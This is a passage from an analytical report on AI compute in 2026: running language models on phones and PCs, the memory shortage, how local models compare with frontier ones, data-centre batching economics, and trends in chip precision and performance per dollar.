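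Quantisation reduces the energy per token, but it doesn't necessarily keep the phone cooler. If software generates tokens as fast as the memory allows, the memory is equally busy whether the model's weights are stored in 4 bits or 2. With 2-bit weights, the phone uses about as much power as with 4-bit weights and finishes the answer in half the time. It runs cooler only if the software also limits the speed.

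Small devices are also less efficient than data centres. Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided the accuracy of a model's answers by the power the chip drew while producing them. Data-centre chips scored at least 1.4 times as high as local chips running the same models. The researchers sent one request at a time, which removes the data centre's advantage from batching, so the gap in ordinary service is probably wider. On the Apple computer, they measured only the GPU's power, not the whole chip's.

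### What an NPU speeds up

The NPU in a phone or laptop mainly shortens the wait before an answer begins. For a 3-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, the Snapdragon X Elite's peak speed and bandwidth give:

| Task | Time for the arithmetic | Time to read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a 2,000-token prompt | 270 ms | 12 ms |
| Generating one token | 0.13 ms | 12 ms |

An NPU twice as fast would cut the time to process the prompt to about 130 milliseconds, but each generated token would still take 12 milliseconds because that time depends on memory bandwidth. Manufacturers' ratings in trillions of operations per second are therefore a poor guide to how fast a chatbot will write on the device.

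The NPU can still save energy during generation by doing the arithmetic more efficiently than a CPU or GPU. It also helps with tasks that reuse each weight many times, such as recognising speech or analysing images.

Spare arithmetic capacity can partly make up for a shortage of memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites a result in which Llama 3.2 1B, Meta's 1-billion-parameter model, outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model by searching through a tree of possible answers. A device can extend several branches of this tree in one batch. The smaller model needs an eighth of the memory for its weights, but the extra branches use energy and each needs some cache of its own.

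### Apple's models on a phone

By 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4-bit precision, according to the same survey. Apple has published more detail than most companies about how it fits models into a phone.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model with about 3 billion parameters, which Apple trained with 2-bit quantisation. At exactly 2 bits per weight, the weights would take 0.75 gigabytes, compared with 6 gigabytes at 16 bits. The true size is probably somewhat larger. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes the method as low-bit palettisation rather than a uniform 2-bit scheme. In palettisation, each weight is an index into a small table of values.

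Apple also changed the model's layers to shrink the cache and shorten the wait for the first token. Only the first 62.5% of the layers compute keys and values, and the remaining 37.5% reuse them, which makes the cache 37.5% smaller. Because the later layers add nothing to the cache, the model can skip them almost entirely while it processes a prompt, which reduces the time to the first token by about 37.5%. A 300-million-parameter network turns each image into 144 tokens, so a photograph takes up no more of the cache than a paragraph of text.

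For 2026, Apple kept a 3-billion-parameter dense model and improved its quality. Apple's own graders preferred the new version's answers on 45.6% of text prompts and the 2025 version's answers on 23.3%. For its most capable chips, Apple also added a 20-billion-parameter model that activates 1 to 4 billion parameters, depending on the task.

At 4 bits each, 20 billion parameters would take nearly 11 gigabytes, almost all the memory of a high-end phone. Apple instead keeps the full model in flash storage and copies only the experts it needs into working memory. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model picks new experts for every token, but flash is too slow to load them that often. If flash delivered 4 gigabytes per second and each token needed 1 gigabyte of new experts, the phone could produce at most four tokens per second.

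Apple's model therefore works as follows:

1. A small dense part of the network reads the prompt and selects a set of experts.
2. The phone copies those experts from flash and combines them with shared experts that are always active.
3. The result runs from working memory like an ordinary dense model.
4. The model reselects its experts from time to time during a long answer.

With the same assumed figures, loading the experts would add a quarter of a second per selection instead of per token. The choice is coarser, because one set of experts has to serve many tokens. The number of active parameters also varies with the task. Dictation uses only 1 billion, and Apple's graders preferred its results to the previous system's by 44.7% to 17.6%. Apple still uses a larger model in data centres for complex reasoning and for tasks that require the model to use other software.

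### The memory shortage of 2026

Local models need more memory at a time when data centres are buying up much of the supply. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that the research firm IDC estimates AI orders and supply agreements now account for about half of the available capacity for DRAM (working memory) and NAND (flash storage). In August, IDC's Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) wrote in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that memory and flash costs had risen by over 300% in a year. Apple's use of flash saves working memory, but flash is also in short supply.

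Memory now costs phone makers more than the main processor, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Wang's *Memory costs overtake smartphone chip costs* (2026). In the cheapest phones it accounts for up to 64% of the total cost, as Killian (2026) reports in *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages*. IDC's December forecast shows the effect on sales and prices. Some entries are calculated from the growth rates Gangwar gives.

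| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The average phone price rises by half in two years, partly because cheap phones are disappearing. IDC expects increases of 10–30% for individual brands. It also expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that memory costs are pushing affordable PCs off the market.

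Shipments have been hard to predict. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the steepest fall yet, to 255 million phones in the quarter. Between August and December, IDC improved its forecast for 2026 from a fall of 16.7% to one of 14%, but cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones. Early buying may explain part of this. TrendForce's *Early Purchases Lift 2026 Smartphone Production Above Expectations* (2026) describes consumers buying early to avoid higher prices in 2027.

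The shortage also affects how much memory each phone has. In May, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that the price of LPDDR5X, a current type of phone memory, would rise by 78–83% in one quarter. It described makers settling on 12 gigabytes for high-end phones, with fewer offering 16. For mid-range phones, it described a return to 8. The table shows how much of each phone's memory three models' weights would take up. The 4-bit figures use 0.54 bytes per parameter.

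| Phone | Memory | 3 billion parameters, 2 bits | 4 billion, 4 bits | 20 billion, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | 12 GB | 6% | 18% | 90% |
| Mid-range | 8 GB | 9% | 27% | does not fit |
| Entry-level | about 4 GB | 19% | 54% | does not fit |

TrendForce still expected the average phone sold in 2026 to have 8.5 gigabytes of memory, 10% more than in 2025, but that average rises when makers stop selling phones with 2 or 3 gigabytes, even if no other phone gains memory. So a developer who wants a model to run on most new phones has to plan for roughly the same memory as before, and fewer people are buying new phones.

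Forecasts differ on when the shortage will ease. TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2028, according to *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), a report on the Japanese phone news site すまほん!!. IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028, and Gangwar cites industry sources who think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030. Meanwhile, TrendForce says phone makers are working with app developers to reduce memory use and are expanding cloud services.

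## How much work local models can take over from data centres

Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card perform as well as the world's best models did 6 to 12 months earlier. On standard tests, a home computer can therefore do much of what needed a data centre a year ago. How much work moves to local models depends on how many of today's queries need a stronger model, and on what data centres charge to answer the others.

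### The lag behind the best models

Epoch AI set the size limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 generation of graphics cards and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then collected test scores for the best models of any size and for the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) under the limit. For each test, it fitted a straight line to each group's record scores over time and calculated the lag as the average distance between the two lines.

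| Measure | What it captures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | combined score on many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | users' votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 reached 75%.

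Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The 12-month lag in users' votes is consistent with this, although small models were catching up on that measure, gaining 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for the leading models. The size limits are also based on texts of 8,000 tokens. With the larger cache that Epoch AI assumes for long reasoning, EXAONE 4.0 would not fit on an RTX 5090.

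Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, but later scores suggest that the lag has not grown. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scores 42 on the index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. GPT-5 was set to medium reasoning, so the lag behind the best model was probably longer.

In August, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point below GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months before GLM-5.2. These dates put Qwen 3.8 27B at least five months behind GPT-5.4.

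The newest local models are harder to compare with closed ones. Qwen4-35B-A3B was released in early December, according to Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026). It already shares first place among open-weight models of 4 to 40 billion parameters in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, but that ranking uses a different scale and leaves out closed models. The lag of open-weight models of any size gives a rough lower limit on how far local models trail closed ones. Epoch AI found that this lag had averaged four months since January 2026, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

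Small models are much further behind in factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis tested how much models know and how well they avoid inventing answers. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30, and Artificial Analysis attributes the difference between the two Qwen models to size, which longer reasoning cannot make up for. A local model can look facts up on the web, but then part of the user's question leaves the device.

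### A million queries

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, tried to measure what share of ordinary requests a local model could handle, which test scores don't show. They used about a million queries, each consisting of one question and one answer. Half were real ChatGPT prompts from the WildChat collection, and nearly all the others were reasoning problems from NaturalReasoning. They ran more than 20 local models, which they defined as those with up to 20 billion active parameters.

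The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3% of queries successfully. At least one of the 20 or so models tested succeeded on 88.7% of queries.

| Query set | Queries | Best single local model | At least one local model | Best single frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 500,000 | 88.9% | 97.8% | 89.5% |
| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | 64.9% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | 80.4% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
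| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 26,500 | 51.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% |
| Simple average | | 71.4% | 88.9% | 81.6% |

To reach 88.7% in practice, a user would need all the models and a way of knowing in advance which one would be right. Some of the increase is also luck. MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that local models beat cloud models on three of the four sets, but that comparison uses the best of 20 or more local answers to each question, while the cloud scores on those three sets are the same as those of the best single frontier model. In one-to-one comparisons, frontier models lead by about 10 points on average, and by hardly anything on chat.

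Both headline figures appear to be simple averages of the four sets, which gives 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions the same weight as 500,000 chats. The share of NaturalReasoning problems that at least one local model solves is also much lower in the paper's breakdown by occupation, at 63.0% instead of 88.3%. Averaging this with the 98.4% for chat gives 80.7%, the share the paper uses to estimate savings.

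### What counted as a good answer

Three of the query sets have reference answers, but the chat set does not, so a language model compared each local chat answer with one from Qwen3-235B. A win or a tie counted as success, even though two equally wrong answers could tie. Qwen3-235B was a leading open-weight model in August 2025 but not the best model available, so "as good as the frontier" here means as good as a strong open model with its reasoning mode switched off.

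The chat results are another reason for caution, because by this rule gpt-oss-120b succeeded on about 89% of chats and GPT-5 on only 82%, which is hard to believe as a ranking of ability. The judge also scored open-ended answers for qualities such as concision and creativity, so the measure may partly reflect style. One appendix names GPT-4o as the judge and another names Qwen3-235B, which would have been comparing answers with its own.

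The 71.3% also assumes a computer with enough memory for gpt-oss-120b, about 65 gigabytes for the weights alone. Smaller models managed less:

| Model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.4% |

On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B got 38.0% of a test subset right and took 37 seconds per query. On a desktop with Apple's M4 Max chip, it got 44.5% right and took 3.5 seconds per query.

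### Accuracy per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* measures efficiency as accuracy divided by average power. The last row of this table shows average power, calculated by dividing accuracy by efficiency.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Chip | Quadro RTX 6000 | RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Correct answers | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
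| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 |
| Implied power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 (71.3 ÷ 23.2) and lower power a factor of 1.7 (293 ÷ 171). This measure excludes speed, so a chip that takes twice as long at the same power gets the same score. Accuracy per joule, which includes the time taken, rose 18-fold over 16 months, and hardware contributed a factor of 5.9.

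The hardware factor of 1.7 is uncertain. The same calculation for four Qwen3 models implies that the M4 Max draws about 352 watts, twice the figure for gpt-oss-120b. A mixture-of-experts model like gpt-oss-120b does less arithmetic per token, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the difference. At 352 watts, accuracy per watt would have risen only 2.6-fold, all of it from better models. The 1.4-fold advantage of data-centre chips is the ratio of 352 watts to the 253 watts implied for Nvidia's B200, so it depends on the same figure.

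The factor of 3.1 for models is more reliable, though its starting point may be too low. This is because the paper lists the 2023 model as Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, which is normally the version that hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

### Why a data centre can do it more cheaply

The efficiency comparison ran one query at a time on every chip, but a data centre serves many users at once. Suppose a provider pays $2 an hour for an H100 and uses it to run an 8-billion-parameter model in 16 bits. The weights take up 16 gigabytes, and each user's KV cache takes up 0.2 gigabytes. The chip can read the weights once for all the users, but it has to read each user's cache separately.

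| Users in batch | Weights read per token | Cache read per token | Tokens per second for each user | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 0.2 GB | 207 | $2.69 |
| 16 | 1 GB | 0.2 GB | 174 | $0.20 |
| 64 | 0.25 GB | 0.2 GB | 116 | $0.07 |
| 300 | 0.05 GB | 0.2 GB | 44 | $0.04 |

Serving 16 users at once on one chip cuts the cost 13-fold, and each user still gets 84% of the speed a single user would get. Beyond 64 users, most of the data the chip reads comes from the caches, so adding more users saves less. At 300 users, the caches nearly fill the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory.

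Batching saves energy too. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a B200, each query took 6,449 joules on its own and 548 in a batch of 64. Their results for the M4 Max imply about 15,100 joules per query, 28 times as much as the batched B200. These figures leave out cooling and the rest of the server, but these would have to use a very large amount of energy to close the gap. The difference hardly matters to a single user, because 15,100 joules of electricity costs about 0.06 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

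A personal device is also idle most of the time. Someone who generates 50,000 tokens a day at 100 tokens per second uses it for about eight minutes a day. If they bought a $2,500 graphics card for this and kept it for four years, the card would cost $1.71 a day, or $34 per million tokens. If it ran day and night, the card would cost 20 cents per million tokens, plus about 25 cents for electricity at 600 watts. Cloud providers charged the same total, 45 cents per million output tokens, for Qwen3-32B in August 2025, and prices have been falling. So a card bought only to save money on a model of that size would have had to run non-stop to break even.

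Someone who already owns the card for games or work pays only the extra 25 cents for electricity, which is less than the cloud price. Subscriptions cost $20 to $200 a month, according to Ackerman (2026) in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, so $2,500 would pay for ten years of the cheapest or about one year of the most expensive. A subscription also includes much stronger models than the card can run. According to Ackerman, the best versions of the new computers designed for local AI have 128 gigabytes of memory, which is expensive during the current shortage.

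Data centres could also run short of capacity. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of computing power for inference, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, providers may have more reason to move work to their customers' devices.

### Routing between local and cloud models

A router is a program that sends each query either to a small model or to a large one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated one handling 80.2 million queries in a day. Four small models ran on M4 Max computers, and Qwen3-235B ran on H200 data-centre chips in batches of 16. The table shows the savings compared with sending every query to Qwen3-235B.

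| Router | Energy saved | Computation saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The lower rows are almost exactly 80% and 60% of the top one. The simulation assumes that every misrouted query goes to the large model, so mistakes reduce the savings but not the quality of the answers. A real router would sometimes send a hard question to a small model, and the user would get a worse answer or wait for a second one from the large model.

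The savings come mainly from using smaller models, as the paper acknowledges, rather than from local hardware. A provider could run the same small models in batches in its own data centre and probably save more energy. The cost figures are cloud prices for the small models, with Qwen3-4B counted as free, so they don't measure the cost of running models locally. The simulation is therefore good evidence for sending easy queries to small models, but it gives no cost or energy reason to run those models on the user's device.

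### Which work moves

The better reasons to run a model locally are privacy, short delays, offline use and hardware the user already owns. Sensitive documents can stay on the device, but providers then can't see misuse. A local model works on a plane or with a poor connection. It also avoids network delays, but that helps only with short outputs, since a phone generates long answers far more slowly than a data centre.

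Dictation, autocomplete, short summaries and simple rewriting fit these conditions well. People do these tasks frequently, the outputs are short and the text is often private. The tasks also resemble the chat queries on which local models came closest to the frontier. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of ChatGPT queries involve practical guidance, looking for information or writing. However, small models have weak factual knowledge, so they are a poor choice for many questions about facts. Technical reasoning is also harder to move to local models. In architecture and engineering, at least one local model succeeded on 98.9% of chats but only 40.8% of reasoning problems.

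Long agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are likely to stay in data centres. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 on 80 tasks in a computer terminal, using an M4 Max and then eight H100s. The compressed version on the M4 Max completed 37.5% of the tasks, compared with 39.7% on the H100s, but took 11 times as long and used 2.9 times the energy. A user might accept that for an overnight job. The largest models don't fit on personal devices.

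Less work has moved to local models than these results would allow. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, data centres still handle most queries. OpenClaw, a personal agent program that runs on the user's own computer, had more than 131,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026, but stars measure interest, not use. Many models that would fit on a graphics card run in data centres anyway. For example, Artificial Analysis lists nine companies that host Gemma 4 31B and seven that host Qwen3.6 35B A3B. Apple divides the work in its own products, with dictation on the phone and complex reasoning in data centres.

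Moving most queries to local devices might still leave most of the computation in data centres. Suppose 80 out of 100 queries are simple and need 500 tokens each, while the other 20 need 20,000 tokens of reasoning each. Moving the simple ones would remove 80% of the data centre's queries but only 9% of its tokens. It would remove an even smaller share of the arithmetic if the hard queries go to a larger model.

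## What chip specialisation and precision contribute to compute trends and forecasts

If most AI computation stays in data centres, its supply depends on how many AI chips companies buy and how much each chip can do. Chips have become faster because manufacturers fit more circuits on them, designers devote more of those circuits to matrix multiplication, and the circuits work on numbers with fewer bits. Forecasts often combine these three sources of improvement in one growth rate, although one can stop while the others continue. Developers can move from 16 bits to 8 only once, for example, while manufacturing can keep improving for as long as the industry finds ways to shrink transistors or build bigger chips.

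### Speed at a fixed precision

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, held the number format constant at 16-bit floating point to exclude gains from narrower numbers, and found that performance grew 36% a year. Tensor cores and new formats added further gains.

When Epoch AI introduced its database of AI chips, it gave a figure of around 20% a year for growth in raw operations per second, lower than the 36% above. Over a decade, 36% a year compounds to a 22-fold increase and 20% to only a 6-fold one. Nvidia's data-centre chips fit the higher figure better. The H100's ordinary circuits perform about 66 trillion FP32 operations per second, 17 times as many as the K20X of 2012, which is growth of about 33% a year.

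Epoch AI estimated in 2023, from limited data, that moving from FP32 on ordinary circuits to FP16 on tensor cores made a chip roughly ten times as fast. The table gives Epoch AI's estimated speed-ups over FP32 on the same chip. The last column shows how long ordinary growth, at one doubling every 2.3 years, would take to match the average speed-up.

| Format on tensor cores | Average chip | H100 | Equivalent years of ordinary growth |
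|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5× | 7× | 5.3 |
| FP16 | 8× | 15× | 6.9 |
| INT8 | 13× | 30× | 8.5 |
| INT4 | 18× | – | 9.6 |

Much of the speedup from low-precision formats comes from specialised circuits rather than narrower numbers. TF32 values occupy 32 bits in memory, as FP32 values do, but the multiplier uses fewer mantissa bits. The H100 processes TF32 seven times as fast as FP32. Each further halving of the width roughly doubles the speed.

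Memory bandwidth grew more slowly over the same period, by about 18% a year, doubling roughly every four years. It has risen faster in Nvidia's recent chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 8 for the B200, and Rubin reaches 19.2. Bandwidth therefore rose 5.7-fold between 2022 and 2026, while 16-bit speed rose fourfold and 8-bit speed rose ninefold. Memory is falling behind for developers who use 8-bit formats but not for those who use 16-bit formats.

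### Nvidia's thousandfold decade

In the conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), compared the K20X, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion, and attributed the thousandfold increase to four factors. The yearly rates below are calculated from those factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor over ten years | Equivalent growth per year |
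|---|---|---|
| Number formats (FP32 to FP16 to 8 bits) | 16 | 32% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 29% |
| Manufacturing process (28 to 5 nanometres) | 2.5 | 10% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% |

Complex instructions do more arithmetic each time the chip fetches them. By Dally's figures, fetching an instruction and the numbers it uses takes about 30 picojoules. This is 20 times the energy of a half-precision multiply-add, but only about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic in one tensor-core instruction. Little overhead remains, so designers can't repeat most of the gain from complex instructions.

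In his slides, Dally attributes a factor of 16 to number formats but doesn't explain it. The Next Platform, reporting on his work, attributed only a factor of 4 to precision, for the reduction from 32 bits to 8, and a factor of 100 to architecture. Both breakdowns multiply to 400 (16 × 12.5 × 2 and 4 × 100). The 16 is 4 squared, which would fit the rule that a multiplier's size grows with the square of the bit width.

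The chips' rated speeds allow another breakdown:

| Step | Trillion operations per second | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| K20X, FP32 | 3.94 | – |
| H100, FP32 on ordinary circuits | 66 | 17 |
| H100, FP16 on tensor cores | 989 | 15 |
| H100, 8 bits on tensor cores | 1,979 | 2 |
| H100, 8 bits with sparsity | about 4,000 | 2 |

Here the gain with an unchanged format is a factor of 17, far more than the 2.5 that Dally attributed to manufacturing. The H100 has many more transistors than the K20X and uses about three times the power, so some of the gain he attributed to formats and instructions also required more transistors and power. His factors are useful as a rough history, but forecasting 10% annual growth once formats and instructions stop improving would probably be too pessimistic.

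The last doubling comes from sparsity, so for ordinary dense models the decade's gain was about 500-fold.

### What a dollar buys

Companies have limited budgets, so performance per dollar matters more to a forecast than the speed of one chip. In 2026, Epoch AI calculated it across 24 types of chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

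The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went on H100s. It then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, took over. These are Epoch AI's figures for late 2025:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
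| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

Google and Amazon do so well in this comparison partly because Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, while the prices of Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit. If spending shifted towards companies' own chips, the average would rise even without any technical progress. The 49% figure is also based on three years of data and one change of chip generation. Its interval reflects how well a line fits those twelve quarters, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about how good the next generation will be.

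### What the trend leaves out

Epoch AI measured performance as total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules. TPP multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit width of the numbers. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000, and so does one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Doubling a chip's speed by halving the bit width therefore adds nothing to the trend, although a developer who can use the narrower format gets twice as much work done.

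The GB300 is different because halving the width from 8 bits to 4 more than doubles its speed. Nvidia rates it at about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second in FP8 and 15,000 trillion in FP4, so its TPP is about 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4. The GB200's TPP is about 40,000 in both formats.

Two checks indicate that Epoch AI used the 4-bit rating. First, Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's 2016 chip. Dally lists the P100 at 21.2 trillion FP16 operations per second, a TPP of 339. The GB300's 4-bit rating is 177 times that TPP, and its 8-bit rating only 118 times. Second, to score 2.33 on its 8-bit rating, the GB300 would have to cost about $28,000, a quarter less than the GB200 it replaced. On its 4-bit rating, it would have to cost about $42,000, which is far more plausible.

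The GB300's performance per dollar falls from 2.33 to 1.55 when measured at 8 bits, below the GB200's 1.76. Its whole advantage over the GB200 on this measure therefore comes from extra 4-bit throughput. This affects the trend substantially because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in late 2025. Refitting Epoch AI's published data with the GB300 at its 8-bit rating lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. The jump in late 2024 remains because it came from the GB200.

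How much a buyer gained by replacing an H100 with a GB300 depends on the number formats used before and after. The table assumes that a GB300 costs $42,000 and an H100 costs $26,000.

| Change of format | Speed | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits on both chips | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| 8 bits on both chips | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| 8 bits, then 4 | 7.6× | 4.7× |
| 16 bits, then 4 | 15× | 9.3× |
| Epoch AI's measure (TPP) | 3.8× | 2.3× |

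TPP understates the gain for developers who move to 4 bits and overstates it for those who can't. It also leaves out memory. All these figures are peak ratings, which real workloads rarely reach.

### Why narrower formats run out

A chip that handles a fixed number of bits per second can perform eight times as many 4-bit operations as 32-bit ones. Spread over ten years, this eightfold gain amounts to growth of about 23% a year. The gain comes from halving the number of bits three times, and 4 bits can be halved only twice more, so growth that looks steady on a graph cannot continue indefinitely from this source.

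Going from 4-bit to 1-bit numbers could at most quadruple the speed, and the practical gain would probably be smaller. Formats such as NVFP4 also store an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which adds half a bit to each. With that overhead, memory use would fall from 4.5 bits per number to 1.5, a threefold reduction instead of a fourfold one. Experiments have also found heavy losses of quality when both weights and activations drop to 2 bits or fewer.

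If a chip processed a constant number of bits per second, halving the precision would double its speed. This is only approximately true. Rubin's speed more than quadruples from BF16 to FP8 but only doubles from FP8 to FP4, and Trainium3 is no faster at FP4 than at FP8, so chips have already gained most of the benefit of smaller multipliers.

### Two projections to 2030

Both projections start from Rubin, which performs 35 quadrillion dense FP4 operations per second. In both, speed at a fixed precision grows by 36% a year. One projection adds another 23% a year from narrower formats, matching the past average, while the other keeps precision at 4 bits.

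| Year | Format gains continue (quadrillion operations per second) | Bits per number this requires | Format gains end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35 | 4.0 | 35 |
| 2027 | 59 | 3.2 | 48 |
| 2028 | 98 | 2.6 | 65 |
| 2029 | 164 | 2.1 | 88 |
| 2030 | 275 | 1.7 | 120 |

By 2030 the projections differ by a factor of 2.3. Without gains from lower-precision formats, the chip would reach 275 quadrillion operations per second about 2.7 years later. The higher projection requires chips that multiply weights and activations of fewer than 2 bits each, and models that still work well at that precision. That seems unlikely within four years, so the lower projection is the better default.

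Similarly, performance per dollar growing at 40% a year would rise 3.8-fold in four years without format gains and 8.8-fold with them. If the fixed-precision trend slowed to 20% a year, Epoch AI's lower estimate, the chip in the last column would reach only 73 quadrillion operations per second in 2030. The forecast therefore depends almost as much on the rate of progress at fixed precision as on whether format gains continue.

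Both effects are small compared with the growth in the number of chips. A company that doubled its chips every year would have 16 times as many by 2030. Its total computing power would grow about 55-fold without gains from lower-precision number formats and 126-fold with them.

Memory bandwidth could keep text generation from benefiting fully from faster arithmetic. If bandwidth went back to doubling about every four years, it would double by 2030, while arithmetic speed would more than triple even without new number formats. If bandwidth instead kept growing at the pace from the H100 to Rubin, it would rise nearly sixfold and no longer be the tighter limit.

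### What could replace format gains

Dally's 2023 talk listed several candidates, including better use of sparsity, memory stacked on the processor, logarithmic numbers and block scaling. Chip makers have since adopted block scaling.

A logarithmic format stores only the exponent of a number, including a fractional part. Multiplying 8 by 4 then means adding 3 and 2 to get 5, the exponent of 32. Dally calculated a worst-case rounding error of 9% for a 4-bit logarithmic format, compared with 13% for a floating-point format and 33% for integers. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder, because the chip has to convert them back first. Dally proposed grouping products with the same fractional part, so that the chip does the demanding part of the conversion once per group. An FP4 multiplier is already tiny, so simplifying multiplication would help less than it did at 8 or 16 bits, and the main benefit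 at 4 bits may be accuracy.

Sparsity could offer more than the present factor of 2 if chips skipped more weights or skipped activations that are zero. But like narrower formats, it reaches a limit when removing more numbers would make the model worse.

There is also room to reduce energy use. Dally described a test chip using 4-bit integers and block scales that performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the figure he gave for the H100. The chip measured only 0.153 square millimetres and was tested at a very low voltage with half the inputs at zero. A full-sized chip with large memories and fast links would be much less efficient, so the result is better evidence that block scaling uses little energy (0.8% in a test at a higher voltage) than that a tenfold gain is available.

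For inference, the largest recent improvements have come from designing whole systems. Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt from a rack of Rubin chips as from a GB300 rack on recorded sessions of coding agents (Koparkar 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Rubin's rated FP4 speed is 2.3 times the GB300's and its bandwidth is 2.4 times, so most of the difference must come from other sources, such as the links between chips, the software and the test conditions.

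Test conditions can change a benchmark result a great deal. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes two results for Rubin racks from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804, or 161 per user. A newer system's advantage can be enormous at response speeds the older one barely reaches and modest at others, so "up to 30 times" can't be used as a yearly growth rate.

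### Counting in H100-equivalents

Forecasters often convert different chips into H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips by the ratio of each chip's speed to the H100's. The result depends on which number format they use to measure speed. For the narrowest format, the table compares each chip's speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, because the H100 has no 4-bit circuits.

| One chip in H100-equivalents | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Speed in its narrowest format | Memory bandwidth |
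|---|---|---|---|---|
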